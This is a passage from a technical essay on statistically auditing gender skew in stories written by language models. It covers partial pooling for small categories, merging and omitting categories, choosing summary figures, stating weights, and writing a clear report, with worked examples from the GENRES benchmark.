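GENRES has only 20 prompts for each of 54 relationships, such as a school principal and a veteran teacher. An auditor with so few stories in a category can generate more, merge the category with others, leave it out, or estimate its skew partly from the other categories.

### Generating more stories

Generating more stories is usually the first step because it is easy, but the limit is often the number of distinct scenarios. The 20 prompts for the principal and the teacher come from only four scenarios. If stories from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, 20 stories, one per prompt, give about as much information as nine independent stories. Twenty new scenarios with one story each would give more information. A language model can draft them, but someone has to remove the near-copies and the stereotyped ones.

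A shortage of human labels can also limit the estimate. Prediction-powered inference addresses this by using a small set of human labels to correct a judge model's labels on a larger set. Suppose a judge model labels 1,000 stories about couples and finds a gap of −16 points. People label 100 of the same stories and find a gap of −37, while the judge model's gap for those 100 is −13. The judge model's figure is therefore 24 points too high, and the corrected gap is −16 − 24 = −40. The precision of the correction depends on how many stories people label, so ten human labels per category won't be enough.

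*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines this correction with borrowing information between categories. The method first corrects the machine's figure within each category, then pulls the corrected figures towards the machine's predictions by an amount that depends on how reliable those predictions are.

### Merging categories

Merging gives a larger sample at no cost, but it can bring back the cancellation that the breakdown was meant to reveal. With Phi-4's gaps in positive sentences, someone might reasonably merge communal stories (−5.36) with equality stories (+2.76), since neither involves money or rank, and market stories (+1.36) with authority stories (+1.20):

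| Merged category | Gap | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Communal and equality | −1.30 | 1.2 |
| Market and authority | +1.28 | 1.2 |

Both gaps are now about one standard error from zero, and the large communal gap has disappeared. Merging the last three types instead would give +1.77 and leave the communal gap visible. But an auditor would only know to do that after seeing the results, and merging categories because their gaps are similar makes the merged groups look more different from each other than they are.

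Medical researchers have the same problem with "other" categories. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, return to their earlier study of a model that helped decide which patients to move to a dedicated COVID-19 hospital. That study compared white patients, Black patients and everyone else, a group that included both Asian and American Indian patients. The researchers think the model's error rates probably differed within that third group, but a single combined rate couldn't show it.

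Merging makes sense when the audit is about the broader category. A publisher of office dramas may care about colleagues in general and not need separate figures for designers and accountants. The auditor should choose the merged categories before seeing any gaps.

### Leaving a category out

Some organisations publish no results for groups below a minimum size. The main US school assessment, NAEP, requires 62 students, chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The international PISA tests require at least 30 students from at least five schools. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) reports that NAEP's minimum left more than 40 states without a published average for American Indian and Alaska Native students in some years.

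PISA's rule is a good model for story audits because it sets a minimum for clusters as well as individuals. The equivalent would be at least 30 stories from at least five scenarios, and the principal and the teacher would meet neither minimum.

If an auditor leaves out a category's score, the table should still list the category, with the number of stories and a note that there were too few to report a score. Otherwise readers may assume that nobody tested the category or that it had no skew.

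### Partial pooling, step by step

The remaining option is to estimate each category from its own stories and those of the other categories, which is called partial pooling. An unusually large gap in a small category is probably part skew and part luck, so partial pooling moves it towards the average:

$$\text{estimate}_k=\bar d+B\,(d_k-\bar d),\qquad B=\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance}+\text{sampling variance}}$$

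Here $d_k$ is the category's own gap and $\bar d$ is the average over categories. When $B$ is 1, the category keeps its own gap, and when $B$ is 0, it gets the average. For Phi-4, assuming independent stories, the steps are:

1. The average of the four gaps is −0.01.
2. The corrected variance of 10.3 estimates the true one, and the observed variance of 13.2 also includes the sampling variance, so $B$ is 10.3 / 13.2 ≈ 0.78.
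3. The communal estimate is −0.01 + 0.78 × (−5.36 + 0.01) ≈ −4.2.

With clustering, the sampling variance rises from 2.9 to 6.3, the estimated true variance falls to 6.9, and $B$ is about 0.52:

| Relationship type | Raw gap | Pooled, independent stories | Pooled, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | −5.4 | −4.2 | −2.8 |
| Equality | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Market | +1.4 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
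| Authority | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The standard error of a pooled estimate is roughly the original standard error times $\sqrt{B}$. For the communal gap, this gives a 95% interval of about −7.1 to −1.3 if the stories are independent and −6.4 to +0.8 if they are clustered. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the average and $B$ as known.

$B$ is very uncertain with only four categories. The James–Stein estimator, which Herlihy and colleagues include in their comparisons, would use 0.93 here instead of 0.78, and the communal estimate would be −5.0. With dozens of categories, the two methods would nearly agree.

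For GPT-4o, with the same rough standard error, $B$ is about 0.34. Its raw gaps range from −6.5 to −1.6, but its pooled estimates only from −4.9 to −3.2. For Gemini, Janus and the smaller Qwen model, the estimated true variance is zero, so the pooled estimate for every relationship type equals that model's average.

Estimates for small categories move the most toward the average. Suppose the man leads in some relationships and the woman in others, with an average gap of −10 points and a true spread of 10 points. There are 120 independent stories about couples and 20 about a principal and a teacher, and both categories show a gap of +40. $B$ is 0.55 for couples and 0.17 for the principal and teacher, so the estimated gaps are about +17 and −2.

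There is good evidence that partial pooling works on average. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, estimated four small language models' accuracy on particular topics. They repeatedly drew small samples from large question sets, then compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full set. On multiple-choice questions, partial pooling had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the raw topic averages. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and in most tests at least 90% of them contained the right value, slightly short of the intended 95%.

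Pooling didn't help everywhere. On text-generation tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, where most topics had plenty of questions, it raised the mean squared error from 0.0010 for the raw averages to 0.0016. The raw average is enough for a category with thousands of stories from hundreds of scenarios.

### Using what the categories have in common

Simple partial pooling pulls every category towards the same average. But a category such as "old couples in conflict" has more in common with other old couples than with young colleagues. Splitting GENRES by four relationship types, three age groups and two kinds of scenario (conflict and cooperation) gives 24 categories, with 60 prompts each. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues would describe each category's gap as a sum:

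$$\text{gap}=\text{overall}+\text{type}+\text{age}+\text{scenario kind}+\text{interaction}$$

The type, age and scenario terms are main effects, which apply to every category that shares the feature. The interaction is the part of the gap specific to one combination of features. Without interactions, the model describes all 24 gaps with seven numbers: one overall, three for type, two for age and one for scenario.

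Suppose the overall gap is −3 points, communal stories add −2, old characters add −2 and conflict adds −1. The main effects predict −8 for old communal characters in conflict. If the raw gap in that category is −14, the other −6 could be a real interaction or noise. Structured regression uses the lasso, which penalises large terms and sets weakly supported ones to zero. It usually removes small interactions based on a few stories and mostly keeps large ones based on many. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on data held back from it, sets the strength of the penalty.

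Herlihy and colleagues tested this on the diabetes records, where race, age and gender form 32 groups. They trained a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, then drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions from about 74,000. Nearly half the groups in a sample had fewer than 25 patients. Structured regression, simple partial pooling and James–Stein all came much closer to the full-data results than the raw group figures did, especially for small groups. The three methods performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best on small groups. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

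Their second experiment shows how clustering can make an interaction look real. They compared five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found evidence for an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001), as well as a separate effect of each. The separate effects remained after they averaged each speaker's recordings, but the evidence for an interaction disappeared. An auditor should likewise average the stories from each scenario before deciding that old couples are a special case.

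*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sum but estimates how much each kind of term varies. If gaps differ a lot between relationship types and hardly at all between ages, it will pool strongly across ages and weakly across types. It sets the strength of pooling with a formula that estimates the method's own error, so it doesn't have to hold back any of the scarce data for testing.

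The researchers ran five experiments, each time drawing small samples and comparing the estimates with the full data:

| Data | What they evaluated | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | A model predicting where patients go after hospital | Race, sex and age | More accurate than all the other methods, most of all for small groups |
| Adult census data | Llama 3 70B predicting who earns over $50,000 | Race, sex and age | Same |
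| Common Voice recordings | OpenAI's smallest Whisper speech model | Sex and age | About as accurate as a James–Stein method |
| Census data from 50 US states and territories | An income model trained on California | Race, sex and age | Typical error half that of raw group averages |
| Common Voice, split into 20 clusters | The same Whisper model | Sex and age | Error 2 to 3.5 times smaller than with raw averages |

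The last two experiments used a version of SureMap that also borrows from other evaluations of the same model. The states experiment used samples a tenth the size of the full data, and the estimates for two of the 50 states were slightly worse than raw averages. A publisher could use this version to borrow from another publisher's audit of the same story model. Borrowing from audits of different models would be riskier, since the six models in GENRES don't share a pattern across relationship types.

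Most of SureMap's improvement came from the overall average and the main effects. In the state data, adding two-way interactions made the version without outside data slightly worse. For stories, this suggests starting with relationship type, age and kind of scenario, and adding combinations of these only for a clear reason.

Newer work applies similar statistical models to language-model evaluation. *DEPART* (2026) uses one to study why language models score differently across languages, even though many combinations of language and benchmark in its data have only one result. It separates the variation due to the language itself from the part specific to one model or one benchmark. The same analysis of GENRES could estimate how much of the communal gap is common to all models and how much is specific to Phi-4. Partial pooling also serves as a baseline in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability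 Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares its own method with HiBayES, a model that pools results across subdomains. None of these studies measures gender skew in fiction, so nobody yet knows how well their gains would carry over.

### When pooling hides a real skew

The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide the differences a breakdown is meant to reveal. Suppose the true gap for the principal and the teacher is +40 points, meaning the man leads in 70% of the stories. With 20 stories, the pooled estimate would still average about −2, so the category would look balanced to a reader.

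Khodak and colleagues warn that estimates from their own method, SureMap, lean towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that shrinkage lowers the error over all tasks but can undermine valid conclusions about any single one. The average error can fall by 30% while the error in one category rises.

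Yavuz and Kaplan simulated US maths scores and estimated averages for small racial groups in two sets of ten states. The standard model let each state have its own overall level but assumed that differences between racial groups were the same everywhere. Its 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in states similar to the rest of the country, 50% of the time in the most unusual states, and only 2% of the time for Asian students in Alaska.

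The researchers' alternative estimates separately how much each effect varies between states, and pools less where the variation is large. Its intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both sets of states, and its typical error for Asian students in Alaska fell from 18.6 points to 6.8. But it did worse for groups with three or fewer students. In the unusual states, their typical error rose from 8.5 points to 22.3. (The simulation placed the true averages of these tiny groups near the overall average, which favoured heavy pooling.)

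So the problem came mainly from assuming that an effect was the same everywhere. The equivalent for stories would be a model that gives each relationship type its own gap but assumes that old age shifts the gap equally for couples and for bosses. When Yavuz and Kaplan analysed real PISA scores from 78 countries, an ordinary pooling model did about as well as theirs once its effects could vary by country. The standard model's intervals, by contrast, were about six points wide whether a group had 30 students or 500. Intervals that don't widen for small categories are a sign that the model understates uncertainty.

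An auditor can reduce the danger by always reporting the raw gap beside the pooled one, along with the number of stories and scenarios. Readers can then see how much the method changed each figure. In the Phi-4 table, the communal gap shrinks from −5.4 to −2.8 under clustering, which is a reason for caution about quoting either number alone.

The auditor should also check whether the categories are similar enough to pool, for example by comparing each one with the rest. Phi-4's three non-communal types have an average gap of +1.8, and chance could explain the differences among them. The communal gap is 7.1 points below that average, or about 3.7 standard errors if the stories are treated as independent and 2.5 if clustering is taken into account. These figures overstate the evidence a little, because the communal type is the most extreme of four. Still, communal stories may well be a different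 case, and if so, pulling their gap towards the others would be a mistake. Pooling only the other three types would leave the communal gap at −5.4.

When the raw and pooled figures disagree this much, it is best to collect more data. If the auditor expanded the communal scenarios from 72 to 288, with five stories each, and the raw gap stayed the same, the pooled estimate accounting for clustering would move from −2.8 to about −4.4. Generating the same total number of stories from the original 72 scenarios would move it only to −3.2.

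## Choosing summary figures and reporting the breakdown

A careful breakdown gives the reader four or more gaps for every metric. But a developer choosing between models usually wants one or two numbers, and which ones they get can change which model they choose.

### What each summary hides

The table gives five summaries of the gaps in positive sentences from GENRES. All figures are in percentage points, and each relationship type has the same weight.

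| Model | Signed mean | Mean absolute gap | Largest gap, ignoring sign | Highest minus lowest | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | −0.01 | 2.67 | 5.36 | 8.12 | 3.2 |
| Janus | −0.01 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | −4.09 | 4.09 | 6.50 | 4.91 | 1.2 |
| Gemini | −4.20 | 4.20 | 4.82 | 1.82 | 0 |

Phi-4 and Janus look alike on the signed mean but differ on the mean absolute gap, which drops the signs before averaging. The mean absolute gap doesn't show which gender a model favours, so the two figures are most useful together. If they are the same size, as for GPT-4o and Gemini, every category leans the same way. If the signed mean is much closer to zero than the mean absolute gap, as for Phi-4, gaps in opposite directions are cancelling out.

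The largest gap describes only the worst category, so it helps to print its sign and category ("−5.36, communal"). The corrected spread measures only how much the gaps differ between categories after allowing for chance, so a model that favoured women by 20 points in every category would have a corrected spread of zero.

Chance doesn't bias the signed mean, but it inflates the mean absolute gap, the largest gap and the range, because an error in either direction counts as a gap. With the rough standard error of 1.7 points used earlier, a model with no skew would typically have a mean absolute gap of about 1.3 points and a largest gap of about 2.5. Janus is below both, so its figures are not evidence of a skew.

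Chance inflates these summaries more when the categories are finer, because each category holds fewer stories. With 20 stories per category, chance alone would produce a mean absolute gap of nearly 6 points, more than twice Phi-4's figure, so summaries from a coarse breakdown and a fine one are not comparable. Lum and colleagues noted that two software packages for fairness audits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, reported such summaries without a margin of error.

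Averaging absolute gaps can also hide differences between kinds of bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven language models in English and Mandarin. The mean absolute gap over all demographic categories was similar in the two languages, at 0.133 in English and 0.128 in Mandarin. For gender alone it was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, but differences in the other categories offset this gender difference in the overall mean.

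Even the gap for a single category is an average. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) tested models that rate how positive a text is, from 1 to 5. They used pairs of template sentences that differed only in the person mentioned, such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". An average gap of 0.12 could mean that the scores differed by one point in 12 pairs out of 100, or by the full four points in 3 pairs out of 100, so the researchers published tables of the paired scores alongside the averages. For a graded measure in stories, such as the number of decisions each character makes, a small histogram for each category would show whether the gap comes from many small differences or a few large ones.

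A reasonable minimum is to report the signed mean with its interval, the corrected spread, and the largest gap and the category where it occurs, next to the full breakdown.

### Stating the weights

Real users won't ask for the four relationship types in equal proportions, and other weights give other means:

| Weights | Phi-4 | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 70% communal, 10% each of the others | −3.2 | +0.3 |
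| 70% equality, 10% each of the others | +1.7 | −0.5 |

The −3.2 figure is 0.7 × (−5.36) + 0.1 × (2.76 + 1.36 + 1.20). An app for family stories and an app for stories about teammates could use the same model and have average skews in opposite directions. Janus's mean barely changes because all its gaps are small.

Unequal weights also make the mean less precise, because the mean then depends mostly on one category. For Phi-4, raising the communal category from an equal weight to 70% increases the standard error from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points, if the stories are independent.

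A report should state the weights behind its summary figure. If the auditor knows how often users request each relationship type, the report should give two figures, one with equal weights and one weighted by usage. The equal-weight figure makes audits easier to compare, while the usage-weighted figure estimates the average skew in the stories this product's users request. Anyone with the breakdown can recalculate the usage-weighted figure when usage changes.

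Usage weights can make a problem in fiction almost invisible. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether OpenAI's models answered the same request differently for users with typically male and typically female names. Over random English prompts, a judge model found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers. For requests to write a story, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%. The low figure fairly describes chatbot use as a whole, but someone building a story app on that model would need the higher one. (Both are net rates, which subtract reversed stereotypes, so they could hide some cancellation too.)

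### Comparing models and versions

An auditor comparing two models should use the same prompts and category weights for both, and compare their gaps within each category. Janus's gap is closer to zero than Phi-4's in all four relationship types, by 4.9 points in communal stories and by 1 to 2 points in the others. That favours Janus for any mix of stories, even though the two models' signed means are about equal. Only the communal difference is more than two standard errors, though, so the evidence for preferring Janus comes mainly from communal stories.

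Often no model is the least biased on every task. *VIBE* (2026) tested 12 models that respond to recorded speech for bias by gender and accent. The average bias score ran from about 2 on one task to about 14 on another, and models with low bias on one task sometimes had much more on another. For this reason, *VIBE* calls a single global score misleading.

When comparing two versions of a model, reporting the signed gap for each also shows changes in direction that the size of the gap alone would hide. When Xu and Wang had a judge model criticise stories and the original model revise them, the larger Qwen model's status gap went from +0.9 to −0.6 points. Their table correctly lists a 0.3-point reduction in the size of the gap, but the gap also moved 1.5 points towards women. By the same measure, a move from +20 to −20 points would count as no change.

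An attempt to reduce bias can improve every summary and still make one category worse. Suppose a new instruction shifts every gap 20 points towards women:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and employees | +40 | +20 |
| Clients and consultants | +30 | +10 |
| Teammates | +20 | 0 |
| Couples | −10 | −30 |
| Signed mean | +20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | 25 | 15 |

The signed mean is now perfect and the mean absolute gap is smaller, but the skew in stories about couples has tripled.

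Something similar happened with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) took prompts for videos of people in various jobs and added an instruction to avoid bias. Videos of jobs associated with men moved closer to neutral, but videos of nurses and elementary school teachers, which already leaned towards women, did so even more. Each set had only 30 videos, so the results for single jobs are uncertain, but the instruction moved the videos towards women across all the jobs and awards tested.

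Balance within categories can also differ even when the overall average is the same. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, two prompts designed to reduce bias each led Llama 3.1 70B to make 50.3% of its characters women. The simpler prompt, which asked for equal and balanced proportions, produced an exact balance in 21 of 25 occupations. The other prompt, which included the model's own explanation of its bias, did so in 17. For GPT-4 Turbo, the explanation prompt did slightly worse than no intervention, with 8 balanced occupations instead of 10. Each occupation had one batch of 24 stories, so differences this small could be due to chance.

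In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one kind of bias affects others. They applied four mitigation methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias each time. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments, while scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks.

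These figures don't necessarily mean that stereotyping increased, because the score combines bias with coherence:

$$\text{score}=\text{coherence}\times\frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}$$

Here $S$ is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. Suppose a method reduces $S$ from 60 to 55 but also reduces coherence from 90 to 75. The combined score falls from 72 to 67.5, although the model has become less biased. An auditor who wants to know how both fairness and quality changed should report $S$ and coherence separately.

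### When the prompts explain the difference

A difference between two categories may come from the content of their prompts rather than from the relationship. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, make a similar point about models that predict outcomes such as income. Even the best possible model can be more accurate for one group than for another if the groups differ in ways that make prediction easier or harder. Their remedy is to reweight the data so that the groups have the same mix of relevant features.

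For stories, the simplest version is to compare like with like. Suppose an auditor inherits 160 stories about couples, mostly conflicts, and 160 about managers and employees, mostly cooperation:

| | Couples | Managers and employees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict stories | −30 (120 stories) | −26 (40 stories) | 4 points |
| Cooperation stories | −10 (40 stories) | −6 (120 stories) | 4 points |
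| All stories as collected | −25 | −11 | 14 points |
| Reweighted to half and half | −20 | −16 | 4 points |

Ten of the 14 points come from the mix of plots. Reweighting makes the estimates slightly less precise, because 40 stories now count as much as 120. If the stories are independent and each has one leader, the standard error of each category's gap rises from about 8 points to 9.

Reweighting works only if the relationship types overlap on the feature being balanced. If every story about a couple takes place at home and every story about a manager takes place in an office, no weights can separate the effect of the relationship from that of the setting, and the auditor has to write new prompts. The auditor should also reweight only by features that the prompt specified. If the prompt didn't specify who gives orders, balancing the stories on that would remove part of the skew being measured.

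Equal gaps after reweighting don't show that a model is fair, because it could favour women by 30 points in both categories. Pfohl and colleagues similarly warn that a badly fitted model can pass their check.

GENRES has equal numbers of conflict and cooperation scenarios in each relationship type, so the mix of the two can't explain Phi-4's communal gap, but other differences in content could. The communal prompts include an accident during outdoor sports and a search for a missing pet, while the market prompts are about buying, selling and advice. If Phi-4 describes women more positively whenever something frightening happens, the communal prompts would show a gap even if the relationship made no difference. To test this, researchers could give the same events to other pairs, for example by having two colleagues search for the missing pet.

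### A model report

Suppose the publisher of the fiction app has run the improved design, with 80 scenarios per relationship type and two stories from each. The measure is still who makes the deciding choice. These are invented results:

| Relationship type | Stories | Scenarios | Gap | 95% interval | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | 160 | 80 | −24 | −42 to −6 | −18 |
| Equals | 160 | 80 | −8 | −26 to +10 | −7 |
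| Buyer and seller | 160 | 80 | +2 | −16 to +20 | 0 |
| Superior and subordinate | 160 | 80 | +14 | −4 to +32 | +8 |

The intervals assume that nearly every story has a clear decider and that stories from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The text below the table could be this short:

> With equal weights, the mean gap is −4 points (95% interval −13 to +5), where negative values lean towards women. With the app's usage weights (60% couples, 20% equals, 5% buyers and sellers, 15% superiors and subordinates), it is −14 (−25 to −2). The gap differs between relationship types (Q = 9.6, p = 0.02), with a corrected spread of about 13 points, but the test for a reversal of direction was not significant. In the planned comparison, the gap for couples was 38 points further towards women than the gap for superiors and subordinates (95% interval 13 to 63). Among couples, the gap was −34 at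 work and −14 outside work, but the auditors noticed this after seeing the results, and chance could explain it. Two example stories were drawn at random. In the first, a couple is planning a move. Noah finds two flats and Emma signs for the smaller one, so the story is labelled "the woman decides". In the second, Emma, an employee, asks for another week and Noah, her manager, agrees, so the story is labelled "the man decides".

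On average, an equal mix of stories shows no clear skew, but the stories this app's users request probably lean towards women. The planned comparison is strong evidence that the skew in these stories varies by relationship type. The evidence that any type skews towards men is not strong, because the interval for superiors and subordinates includes zero.

Randomly chosen examples help readers judge whether the labels make sense. Hand-picked examples tend to be the most extreme, and readers may remember them better than the table. The full report should also link to all the stories and prompts, name the model version and the judge model, and give the judge's accuracy for each relationship type.

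### Correcting an overclaim

A written summary of a table can overstate what the numbers support. Xu and Wang describe Janus as fairly balanced in positive sentences overall, but add that it "slightly favors male characters in most relationships" and that the skew reverses in equality stories. The gaps for the four relationship types are +0.50, +0.14, +0.17 and −0.86 points. With the rough standard error of 1.7, each gap has a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, so the data don't show which gender Janus favours in any of the four types.

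A more accurate sentence would be: "Janus showed no clear gap in positive sentences for any relationship type, with estimates between −0.86 and +0.50 points and margins of roughly 3 points." This wording allows for a small skew that a larger set of scenarios might reveal.
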